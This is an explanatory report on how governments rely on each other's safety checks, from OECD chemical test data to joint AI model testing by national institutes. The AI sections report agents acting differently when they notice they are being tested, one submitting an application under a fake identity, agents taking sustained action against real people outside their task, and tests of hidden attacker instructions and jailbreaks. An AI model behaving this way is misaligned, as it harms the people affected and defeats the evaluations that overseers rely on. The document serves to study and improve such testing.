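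The package has separate safeguards against incompetent certifiers and political disputes. Switzerland and the European Union's *Amending Protocol to the Agreement* gives each side 60 days to object when the other proposes a new certifier. Either side can contest a recognised certifier's competence later, "in exceptional circumstances", and a joint committee then decides by consensus. If a certifier loses its recognition, its earlier certificates remain valid unless the authority responsible for the certifier limits or cancels them. Customers of a certifier that had done poor work could therefore be better protected than Swiss companies were in 2021, when nobody had criticised their certificates.

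These procedures would not have prevented the 2021 lapse, and neither would joint assessments or surprise audits, because Swiss certifiers did not cause it. To prevent another lapse, the package obliges Switzerland to keep its law equivalent as EU rules change and provides for regular updates to the agreement. If one side refuses an update, the other can go to arbitration. Switzerland would also rejoin EU market surveillance and sit as an observer in the MDCG, where it could hear about problems and rule changes early.

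The obligation to follow EU law is also the part of the package that opponents dislike most. Of the surveyed device companies that rejected the package, 72% objected to institutional provisions of this kind. Swiss voters could therefore reject the package because of the terms meant to prevent another lapse.

A more modest safeguard would be to agree in advance how recognition ends. The EU offered its three-year transition only eight weeks before the deadline, when the two sides were already in another dispute. If the original agreement had guaranteed a transition whenever an update was late, companies would have had time to find new certifiers. Recognition would still have lapsed, but the treatment of existing certificates would not have been up for negotiation.

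Governments can also require each other to give reasons for withdrawing recognition, as the 2017 US–EU agreement on drug inspections does when one side suspends its recognition of an authority. In 2021 the Commission was open about its political reasons for letting the Swiss agreement lapse. If it had instead claimed to doubt the quality of Swiss certification, other countries might have stopped trusting sound certificates, and Swiss certifiers would have had no real fault to correct.

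## The OECD system for accepting safety test data across borders

Factory inspections and device audits mostly examine how a company works. To find out whether a chemical is toxic, regulators also rely on laboratory studies that companies pay for. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, a government must accept a safety study from another participating country if the study meets agreed conditions. It can't make the company repeat the study just because a foreign laboratory carried it out.

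The OECD's council, on which member governments sit, adopted this rule on 12 May 1981. The *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires governments to accept the data "for purposes of assessment", but they interpret the results themselves. Unlike the commitments in PIC/S, this duty is legally binding. It covers non-clinical studies, which include tests on animals and in the environment but not trials on people. The chemicals tested may be industrial chemicals or ingredients of products such as medicines, pesticides and cosmetics.

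### Laboratories that invented results

In the 1970s, regulators had good reason to distrust even the laboratories in their own countries. FDA investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest testing companies in the United States, had faked results in animal studies of drugs and pesticides. Staff had replaced dead rats with healthy ones and reported measurements they had never made. In 1983 a jury convicted three of the company's former officials of fraud.

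A regulator who reads only the final report of a faked study is unlikely to notice the fraud, because invented numbers can look plausible. Fraud is easier to detect if someone can trace each number to a specific animal and day. In 1978 the FDA issued rules on how laboratories must run and document safety studies, known as good laboratory practice (GLP). An international group of experts wrote common GLP principles for the OECD in 1979 and 1980, and the OECD revised them in 1997.

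Governments also wanted to save money and remove barriers to trade. If each country required its own version of a test, a company would have to repeat the test for every market. *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, a case study from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), lists avoiding this duplication and using fewer laboratory animals among the system's aims.

### A shared method and a traceable record

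A study first has to follow an OECD test guideline, which sets out what the laboratory measures and how. There are more than 160 guidelines, on subjects ranging from effects on human health to how a chemical breaks down in the environment. According to the OECD, each is detailed enough for laboratories around the world to test a chemical in the same way. Experts from regulators, academia, companies, and environmental and animal welfare groups help develop the guidelines.

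The study must also comply with GLP, which covers how a laboratory plans, performs, monitors, records, archives and reports its studies, much as GMP covers how a manufacturer makes tablets.

Neither condition is enough by itself. A laboratory could follow a guideline for rat studies exactly but keep no record of which rat received which dose, so nobody could check its results. Another could keep perfect records of a study with too few rats to detect a common side effect.

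### Inspecting the laboratories and their inspectors

In 1989 the OECD required its members to set up national programmes that inspect laboratories and audit individual studies. According to the Government of Canada, it also limited the duty to accept data to countries with such monitoring authorities. Some countries also have separate agreements on good laboratory practice (GLP). The National Academies describe one from 1988, in which the United States and the Netherlands recognised each other's programmes after establishing comparable standards.

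Other countries then check the monitoring authorities. The OECD's working group on GLP picks three experts to visit a country, evaluate its programme and report back. The OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* says these visits cover OECD members and full participants from outside the organisation. The OECD reports that by 2023 the group had internal guidance on choosing team members and a checklist for observers.

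According to the OECD, the duty to accept a study therefore applies when three requirements are met. The study must follow a test guideline and GLP, the national programme must have inspected the laboratory, and that programme must have passed an OECD evaluation. The OECD has evaluated most, but not all, of its members' programmes.

If a country's programme doesn't pass, other governments have no duty to accept studies from any of its laboratories, including the good ones. They can still choose to accept a study, but a company that plans to sell worldwide would probably hire a laboratory elsewhere. This gives a country with a large testing industry a strong reason to pay for competent inspectors. It could also make evaluators reluctant to fail anyone, much as the 2019 deadline put pressure on the FDA to recognise every European inspectorate.

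The OECD can limit the damage somewhat because acceptance depends on the type of product. If a national programme doesn't cover cosmetics, other countries don't have to accept cosmetics studies from its laboratories, but they still have to accept studies of the products it does cover.

Countries outside the OECD can join in two stages, called provisional and full adherence. A provisional adherent must accept other participants' data immediately, but they don't have to accept its data yet. Meanwhile, it builds its monitoring programme, attends the working group and can observe evaluations in other countries to learn what the evaluators will expect. If the working group is satisfied after the three experts' visit, the OECD's council can invite the country to become a full adherent, with the same rights and obligations as a member.

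Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand are full adherents. Thailand joined in September 2020. Full adherence helps a country's chemical companies export and lets its laboratories compete for work from companies in OECD countries.

### A rat study from India to Germany and Japan

Suppose a company wants to sell a new weedkiller in Germany and Japan. It hires a laboratory in India to feed the chemical to rats for 90 days. The laboratory appoints a study director, who is responsible for the whole study and must sign a plan before it begins. The plan specifies the test guideline, the strain and number of rats, the doses, the measurements and the statistical methods. Any later change to the plan needs a reason and the study director's dated signature. This makes it harder to drop an inconvenient measurement after seeing the results.

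The company supplies the weedkiller, so the laboratory needs a way to verify that it received the right chemical. It must also know the purity of the batch and keep a sample. When the rats arrive, staff isolate them until a health check is complete, then give them time to get used to their surroundings.

During the study, technicians sign and date each observation as they make it. If they correct a number, they must leave the old one visible and explain the change. Staff at Industrial Bio-Test hid rat deaths by substituting healthy animals. Under these rules, someone who tried this in the sixth week of a study would have to make the new rat match the delivery records, the cage labels and six weeks of signed measurements.

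An employee who is not involved in the study inspects the work, checks the final report against the raw data, and signs a statement listing the dates of the inspections. The study director then signs the report and takes responsibility for the validity of the data. These internal checks have a weakness, because both people work for a laboratory that the weedkiller's manufacturer is paying.

India's monitoring authority provides the outside check on laboratories. *Monitoring Authority Responsibilities*, from RQA, a professional association for research quality, explains that the authority's inspectors can pick a study and try to reconstruct it from the records. They can do this after the study has ended because the laboratory must archive the plan, raw data, tissue specimens and report. If the laboratory closes without a legal successor, the archive goes to the company that commissioned the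 study.

The company submits the report in Germany and Japan, where officials check whether the study complied with GLP. The OECD's *Guidance for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019) gives them advice on this check. If India's programme covers pesticides and the study meets all three requirements, both countries must accept it.

Regulators can accept the same safety data on a weedkiller and still disagree about what it means. If rats on the middle dose had enlarged livers, German assessors might consider this harmful and set a strict exposure limit, while Japanese assessors might see it as a harmless adaptation and allow more exposure. Each government also decides which kinds of study it requires, so Japan could ask for a test that Germany doesn't need. The European Union's directive on inspecting laboratories likewise excludes the interpretation and evaluation of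 results.

Some of the data are already someone's judgement, which blurs the division between data and conclusions. A pathologist in India decides whether a slide of liver tissue looks abnormal, and the German assessors receive that decision as data. The archived specimens are valuable partly because a second pathologist can examine them.

### How the OECD arrived at €309 million

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its work on chemical safety saves governments and industry a net €309 million a year. The estimate breaks down as follows:

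| Source of saving or cost | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Pesticide tests not repeated | 206.9 |
| Biocide tests not repeated (for example, on disinfectants) | 61.3 |
| Less testing of new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| Tests of existing industrial chemicals not repeated | 0.8 |
| Shared formats for pesticide applications and reviews | 4.2 |
| Cost of running and taking part in the programme | −8.4 |
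| Net saving | 309.5 |

To get these numbers, the OECD compared the present system with an imagined world in which each region had developed slightly different test methods and GLP rules. It asked companies how many tests they would then have to repeat. Pesticide makers said 35%. They also reported that the tests for a new pesticide cost €21.5 million and that they sell an average product in 3.5 regions of the world. The first region needs the tests anyway, which leaves 2.5 where the company might have to repeat them. Governments reported about 11 new pesticides a year, so the calculation is:

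11 pesticides × €21.5 million × 2.5 regions × 35% = €206.9 million

About two thirds of the gross saving therefore depends on one multiplication, and companies that benefit from the system supplied three of the four numbers multiplied. The 35% is the most doubtful, because it estimates what would happen without MAD, which nobody can observe. The OECD considers it conservative, because governments would probably reject more of the data if their methods differed. If the right figure were 20%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €118 million.

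The estimate also leaves out medicines, which could add a lot to the total. Governments review non-clinical data on about 34 new active ingredients a year, and testing each one can cost millions. The total is reasonable evidence that the system saves far more than it costs, but it could be much too high or much too low.

In its slides, the OECD (2026) attributes the €309 million "mainly" to MAD, which is more careful than crediting MAD with all of it, as some OECD pages do. About €9 million of the gross saving comes from shared document formats and from methods that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure or from data on similar chemicals. These prediction methods also account for part of the estimated reduction of 32,702 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals. MAD accounts for about 22,800 of that reduction.

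The OECD put the annual saving at €90 million in 1998 and €177 million in 2010, after adjusting for inflation. The 2019 estimate was 75% higher than the 2010 one, but it was also the first to include biocides. Without them, the increase would be about 40%. The 2019 estimate, which relies on surveys from 2018, seems to be the latest. OECD's *Testing of chemicals* still gave it in July 2026.

### When standard tests lag behind the science

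Critics mainly object that the system favours established tests over better or more relevant ones. Guidelines determine what laboratories look for, so if a chemical causes a harm that no guideline covers, every government can receive the same reassuring study. Regulators had a similar problem with valsartan, because the usual purity tests were not designed to find NDMA.

University researchers often use newer methods that could detect such harm, but few of these researchers work under GLP. The problem became well known through the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics. Many academic studies reported effects at low doses, but regulators gave more weight to a few large studies that followed the guidelines and GLP. Critics objected that GLP shows how well a laboratory documented its work, but not whether it chose a sensitive enough test.

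Defenders of the system can point out that the 1981 decision requires governments to accept standard studies but doesn't forbid them to consider others. They also have good reason to be cautious about academic work, because a journal article rarely includes everything an inspector would need to reconstruct the study. Without GLP, a regulator often has to trust the researchers' account of what happened in the laboratory.

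The OECD has tried to make non-standard studies easier to use. In late 2025 it published guidance on how researchers should produce and report data for regulators, and how regulators should use that data. SETAC, a society of environmental toxicologists and chemists, announced a webinar that would apply the guidance's quality criteria to research on chemicals that may disrupt hormones. The guidance answers part of the criticism, but a government must still accept a standard study from abroad, while it can decide case by case whether a university study is good enough.

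The OECD also amends the guidelines almost every year, and in 2018 its council delegated this to a technical committee to make the process more efficient. Animal welfare campaigners still think the guidelines preserve outdated tests. In *Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development*, PETA complains that animal tests have become entrenched in the guidelines and counts nearly half of the guidelines at the time as "animal-poisoning studies". The Nanotechnology Industries Association, which took part in the February 2026 meeting of the OECD's chemicals committee, says the committee is moving towards non-animal methods.

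Mutual acceptance may slow the move away from animal tests. Once a non-animal method becomes an OECD guideline, every participating government has to accept its results. Until then, a company that uses the method can't be sure foreign regulators will accept the results, so it may do the old animal test as well.

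## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

Under the OECD system, governments agree on a test method before they accept each other's results. They are at an earlier stage with AI models. Since November 2024, government institutes from nine countries and the EU have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to learn why different teams get different results from the same model.

### What an AI evaluation consists of

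To measure how well a model can break into computer systems, an institute can give it "capture the flag" puzzles, which hide a string of text behind a security flaw. The testers choose an exact version of the model and write a prompt, the instructions it receives. They connect it to tools such as a command line so that it can work as an "agent" and take many steps by itself. They limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, it can read and write, which caps the computing it can use on a puzzle. They also set the temperature, which controls how random its output is. The model then tries each puzzle several times, and its score is the share of attempts in which it finds the string.

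Scoring is harder when a test has no single right answer. For example, deciding whether a model helped a user commit fraud requires reading a record of what the model did. Institutes often give this job to a second AI model, called a judge, and have people check its scores.

An OECD guideline would settle most of these choices for a rat study. AI testers still make many of them themselves, so two careful teams can get different scores for the same model.

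### The institutes and their access to models

Most of the institutes test models but do not regulate them. The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the government's science and technology department, and it depends on developers to let it test models before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works with companies by agreement. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The EU's AI Office has more power, because the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

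Institutes can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them, but these are not the most capable models. The UK institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments that tested only open models would therefore learn about new dangers months after they appeared in closed models.

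In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later they changed its mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The UK is its coordinator for 2026.

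### November 2024: one model, three scores

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose easy public tests, because they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn anything new about the model. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores on two of them:

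| Test | Singapore | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | 77.5% | 73.3% ± 0.4 | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet their first scores were more than six points apart. The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in the limit on answer length and in how their software picked out the final answer. After the correction, the British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, which is more than the stated margins of error explain but probably too little to matter.

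The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The American team asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Neither approach is wrong, because a government worried about what a skilled attacker could get out of a model needs the higher score, while one that wants to know how the model performs for ordinary users may prefer the lower.

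A government that received only the 89.9% score could not have known that it reflected a software problem. Like a GMP certificate, a score alone gives a result without the evidence needed to check it.

The American institute also ran a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the testers wrote their examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in other languages.

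### February 2025: ten languages

The second exercise used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore and Japan led the main part, which tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Network members translated test prompts from English into nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran both models in all ten languages on its own testing platform, Moonshot, and a third model evaluated the replies. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

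*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found an average of 85% of one model's replies acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English. The automated judge was less reliable in some languages than others. It disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu.

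Most often, the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what kind of hair the test needs and how to store it. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

Reviewers in two countries can also correctly reach opposite verdicts on the same reply, much as German and Japanese assessors can disagree about the same rat livers. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether the models would help infringe copyright, but Eliot's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016.

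The UK led a smaller part on cybersecurity and ran two sets of tests on Mistral Large using Inspect, its own testing software. This time the teams agreed on their prompting methods before they started. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this made the review faster and the tests more robust.

### July 2025: agents that use tools

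The third exercise tested agents, and every member except the United States took part. Singapore led one half, in which two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks openly asked for help with fraud. Others looked innocent but contained a hidden instruction from an attacker, such as to send the user's private data to a stranger. A safe agent would refuse the first kind and complete the second while ignoring the hidden instruction.

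*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents' average pass rates were about 46% for Model A and 23% for Model B, identifying the models only by letter. Two other models acted as judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. In some cases, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human reviewers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some model judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

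Low ability can also look like safety. Both models seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. But they also failed more often to operate the Farsi versions of the tools, and Canada's reviewers concluded that the models were probably too weak in Farsi to carry out the hidden instructions. The reviewers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves, whereas a government that saw only the pass rate would expect them to become safer.

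Some agents also seemed to notice that they were being tested. One submitted an official application under a fake identity it had created, while describing the task as a simulation. In the English-language tests, reviewers found at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B. Announced factory inspections pose a similar problem, because the factory knows it is being inspected.

The UK led the other half, which tested hacking. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two more models, E and F, on 79 puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The United States did not take part, but the teams used a version of Cybench that its institute, CAISI, had built. After agreeing on a common set-up, they changed one element at a time to see how much each change affected the scores.

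### How far scores move

The hacking tests provide the network's most systematic measurements of how a tester's choices affect a score:

| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | On Intercode, Model E fell from 67.5% to about 62%, and Model F from 56.5% to between 50.8% and 55.6% |
| Removing a command-line or Python tool | Slightly lower scores, because the models usually found another way to run the same commands; token use rose sharply |
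| Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost no extra successes |
| Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Trying each puzzle ten times | Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others; for Model F it was 45 |
| Using Cybench instead of Intercode | Model E fell from 67.5% to 10.5%, and Model F from 56.5% to 8.2% |

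The choice of puzzles affected the results far more than anything else, so a statement that a model "solves 67% of hacking tasks" means little without the name of the benchmark. On a single attempt, about half of the Intercode puzzles could have counted as either a success or a failure. Five attempts removed most of the avoidable uncertainty, but the tests on fraud and data leaks used only one run for each model and language.

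The effect of prompts is less certain than the table suggests. The institutes divided the analysis among themselves, and Seah and colleagues report two different results. A comparison of averages found that the new prompts lowered scores, while a statistical model of all the results together found no significant effect. A government that relied on this report would have to decide which analysis to trust.

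It would also have to read the detailed results as well as the summary. According to the detailed results, a higher temperature hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F, but the list of key findings has the two models the wrong way round.

Faults in the tests made the models look weaker than they were. The instructions for one puzzle named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Neither model ever solved another puzzle, and in a run that the testers examined, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A more capable model might have worked around them, but the scores probably understate what these two could do, which is a worse error than overstating it when testing for dangerous abilities.

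These figures are for two open models from 2025, and some are probably out of date. Extra tokens didn't help Models E and F because they repeated failed approaches or gave up. Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could hide the abilities of stronger models, which may make better use of a larger budget.

### What the institutes agree on in 2026

The network had published no further joint exercise by October 2026, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). It has concentrated instead on written guidance, and in February 2026 it announced eight points of agreement, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they design it, and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat it. They should say whether they tried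 to get the model's best possible performance or to imitate normal use, a difference that caused the reading-test gap in 2024. They should also state how uncertain their results are and check them for faults, for instance by reading transcripts.

The members could not agree on how flexible a common report template should be, or on how much information to share. The disagreement over sharing resembles the dispute over trade secrets in drug inspection reports. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons or details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing this material could help criminals, and developers might train future models on the questions, which would spoil the test. But another government can't fully check a result if it doesn't know what the testers asked.

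The network completed its first best-practice guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make evaluations comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and log and debug tests. It is mainly for independent evaluators outside government. Members plan further guidance, particularly for agents. Common methods should make results easier to compare, but the guidance is advisory and does not oblige any government to accept a result.

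### Britain, the United States and unreleased models

The network's exercises used mostly open models, so they did not show whether governments would share access to unreleased ones. Britain and the United States had already begun to share such access. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum of understanding on testing AI models together. Later that year their institutes published joint evaluations of two models they had tested before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, which added to the other's evidence but did not replace the other's work.

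American support for this kind of cooperation has since become less predictable. CAISI hosted the network's San Diego meeting in December 2025, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency that CAISI is part of, said it would continue to advocate for American interests in the network. However, the United States has not run a model in a published network exercise since the first.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released that week (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, citing Politico). A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model and that "they're American companies". The White House also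 wanted time to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

The White House withdrew the request less than three weeks later, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can again give Britain early access without defying the administration. Nobody had publicly questioned the competence of Britain's testers, just as the EU had found no fault with Swiss device certifiers in 2021. But the Swiss certifiers could still inspect factories in Switzerland, while an AI institute can't test an unreleased model once it loses access.

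The dispute was about who would test first and did not involve Britain using American results. Using them would be especially hard if the American tests were classified, which is a real possibility for tests of hacking ability. Britain would then need permission to see the methods as well as the conclusion.

In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, after restricting the agents' internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the new restrictions may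 lower some scores and make them harder to compare with earlier ones.

The incident gives governments another reason to rely on each other's tests, because each time a dangerous hacking test is repeated, an agent could harm someone.

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the renewed partnership puts more emphasis on sharing information about the risks and abilities of advanced models. The two countries are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

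### The closest anyone has come to reliance

There are proposals for mutual recognition of AI tests, but no government has publicly accepted another's result in place of its own test. In drug regulators' terms, the institutes share information and sometimes share work.

The closest instance is the division of labour within the joint exercises. Adan and colleagues examined the published record and found that only four of the ten members ran any models in the second exercise, and six of nine did in the third. The others worked on another institute's results. For the third exercise, for example, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on Moonshot, and Kenya's reviewers then assessed the agents' behaviour in Kiswahili. The reviewers had the full record of what each agent did, but they had to trust that Singapore had used the right model and settings,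 much as a regulator doing a desk assessment trusts that a foreign inspector visited the right production line.

Adan and colleagues see a problem in this arrangement. No records show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, and the lead institutes controlled the testing platforms and most of the scoring rules. In the third exercise, the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya, which could best spot errors in Kiswahili, had little control over the judges. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or lacked the means to do more. A country that never runs a model itself will find it harder to notice when another country has run one badly, though relying on Singapore's runs may be a sensible use of a small budget.

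Kenya also risked little by trusting Singapore, because no government had to make a decision based on the results. The organisers of the second exercise warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was safe to release. The FDA takes a risk when it relies on a French inspection, and no AI institute has yet taken a comparable risk on another institute's test.

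## What governments would need before relying on each other's AI tests

Nine conditions recur across the drug, device and chemical arrangements, though no arrangement met all of them equally well. AI testing partly meets some of them. Governments could create most of the rest, but they need substitutes for a few.

| Condition | Closest precedent | AI testing now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | OECD test guidelines | Network guidance on automated tests only | Could build |
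| Legal power to test and to use foreign findings | Drug regulators' right to enter factories; the 2012 US law | The EU's AI Office has such power; most institutes test by agreement | Needs a substitute in most countries |
| Competent, independent staff | Training files and conflict-of-interest questionnaires | Skilled teams in some institutes, but no common check on them | Could build |
| Observed work | PIC/S observed inspections | Joint exercises in which teams read each other's transcripts | Could start now |
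| Full report | US–EU inspection reports | Detailed logs, but no agreed template | Could start now |
| Protection of secrets | The FDA's written commitments with European regulators | Case-by-case arrangements | Needs a substitute for the most dangerous results |
| Alerts | US–EU alert system | Promises to share information | Could start now |
| Re-checking | Audits every few years | Repeat tests of models, but no audits of institutes | Could build, at shorter intervals |
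| Right to refuse | US–EU safeguard clause | Complete, since no institute has to accept anything | Has it, but often can't test for itself instead |

### Standards and legal power

The arrangements differed widely in how much they needed common standards. French inspectors apply European GMP rules and FDA inspectors apply American ones, but this causes little trouble because each side takes the facts from the other's report and judges them itself. The OECD has to be stricter about common standards because a toxicity result depends on how the laboratory ran the study. AI tests are more like toxicity studies than factory inspections, because the choice of puzzles alone can change a model's score severalfold.

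The international network of institutes, now called NAAIMES, has produced the nearest thing to an OECD guideline. Its *Best Practice* (2026) covers automatically graded tests of what a model can do. It leaves out how to interpret results, as well as tests of agents, of safeguards and of how much a model helps someone do harm compared with, say, an internet search. Governments worried about hacking or biological weapons care most about these subjects. However, many of the practices would also suit tests of agents. The network built on AI 800-2, draft NIST guidance that does cover agents, but only in automated benchmark tests, which NIST acknowledges can't serve every purpose.

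Formal standards bodies may be too slow to fill the gap. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), they typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can start sooner. That is far too slow for a set of hacking puzzles used to test AI, but probably fine for rules on record-keeping. The OECD already covers test methods and record-keeping separately, in its test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice.

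AI institutes could do the same, and they have much of the second half. NAAIMES wants testers to keep complete logs of the tested model and any AI judge, and to record the model version, the hosting company, the exact code and all settings. It also considers it best practice to write down and approve the experiments before testing begins, as is done with the study plan for a rat study.

Legal power is harder to obtain. Drug regulators can enter factories in their own territory, but Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power and relies on goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. The model that Anthropic held back in September was its second in a month, according to Kelly.

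The device programme MDSAP shows that a contract can replace legal power. Its private auditors have no right to enter a factory, but a manufacturer that turns them away loses the Canadian market. An AI developer loses much less by refusing to let an institute test its models. A government could change that, for example by buying only models that an institute has tested.

The receiving government also needs a regulatory decision that the test can inform. The FDA uses a French inspection report to decide whether to inspect a factory itself, and the AI Office could use a foreign test when it enforces the AI Act. An institute that only advises, in a country with no rules on AI models, can read a foreign report but has no inspection or licensing decision to base on it.

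### Staff, observed tests and full reports

Because governments fund the AI institutes, the institutes avoid the conflict of interest that device auditors have when manufacturers pay them. But an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access may worry about losing access to the next model if it publishes a damaging report. Canada's institute asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer (ISED, *What information should AI evaluators share?*). Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't remove the pressure on the institute to protect its access.

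Assessors would also need to ask about testers' former employers and shareholdings. According to a commentary from the think tank CEPA, the British institute's hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading labs helped build companies' trust. These hires are the people best able to test a model, but some may have friends at the company that made it or a financial stake in it.

Drug and device regulators watch little of each other's work before they rely on it. A PIC/S team observes two or more inspections and MDSAP regulators watch three audits, while the FDA asked each European authority for one observed inspection and three other reports. Nobody has shown that observing three is better than observing one, and it seems to matter more that outsiders see the work at all.

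Observers of an AI test should sit in when the team writes its prompts, chooses the model's tools, and decides whether a failed puzzle was too hard or broken. There is little point in watching a computer run the puzzles overnight. Observers can then repeat the test if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. Factory inspectors can't do this, because a factory is never exactly the same as it was on the day of the visit. The repeated test's scores may still differ a little, because a model's answers vary even at a temperature of zero.

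A pass or a single score reported without further detail would be an even weaker basis for reliance than a device certificate. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in which questions the testers picked, runs from 74% to 89%, so a model with 87 correct answers may be no better. ISED's minimum contents for a report include this uncertainty, the test's purpose and method, and the model's version and settings.

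### Alerts, re-checks and refusals

Governments can warn each other about problems before they recognise each other's inspections. Alerts were the only part of the 1998 US–EU agreement that worked. The agreement's later text, in the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), requires each side to have a system for telling the other about defects, recalls and counterfeits "proactively and with the appropriate speed". AI alerts might cover stolen model weights, a newly discovered way round a model's safeguards, or an agent that escapes from a test.

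Some of what governments would need already exists. Britain and Canada have agreed to improve information-sharing, including through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership for sensitive reports, according to the Cabinet Office. In October 2026, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. Those reports will help other governments only if the US government passes them on. Even rivals might share warnings. According to CEPA, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, can imagine warning China about a model that could help build a biological weapon.

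Regulators re-check each other at very different intervals. They visit MDSAP auditors' head offices every year, but audit each European drug inspectorate every five or six years. The long interval seems tolerable for drug inspectorates because they have done similar work for decades. It seems less suitable for Britain's AI institute, which opened in November 2023 and is only about three years old.

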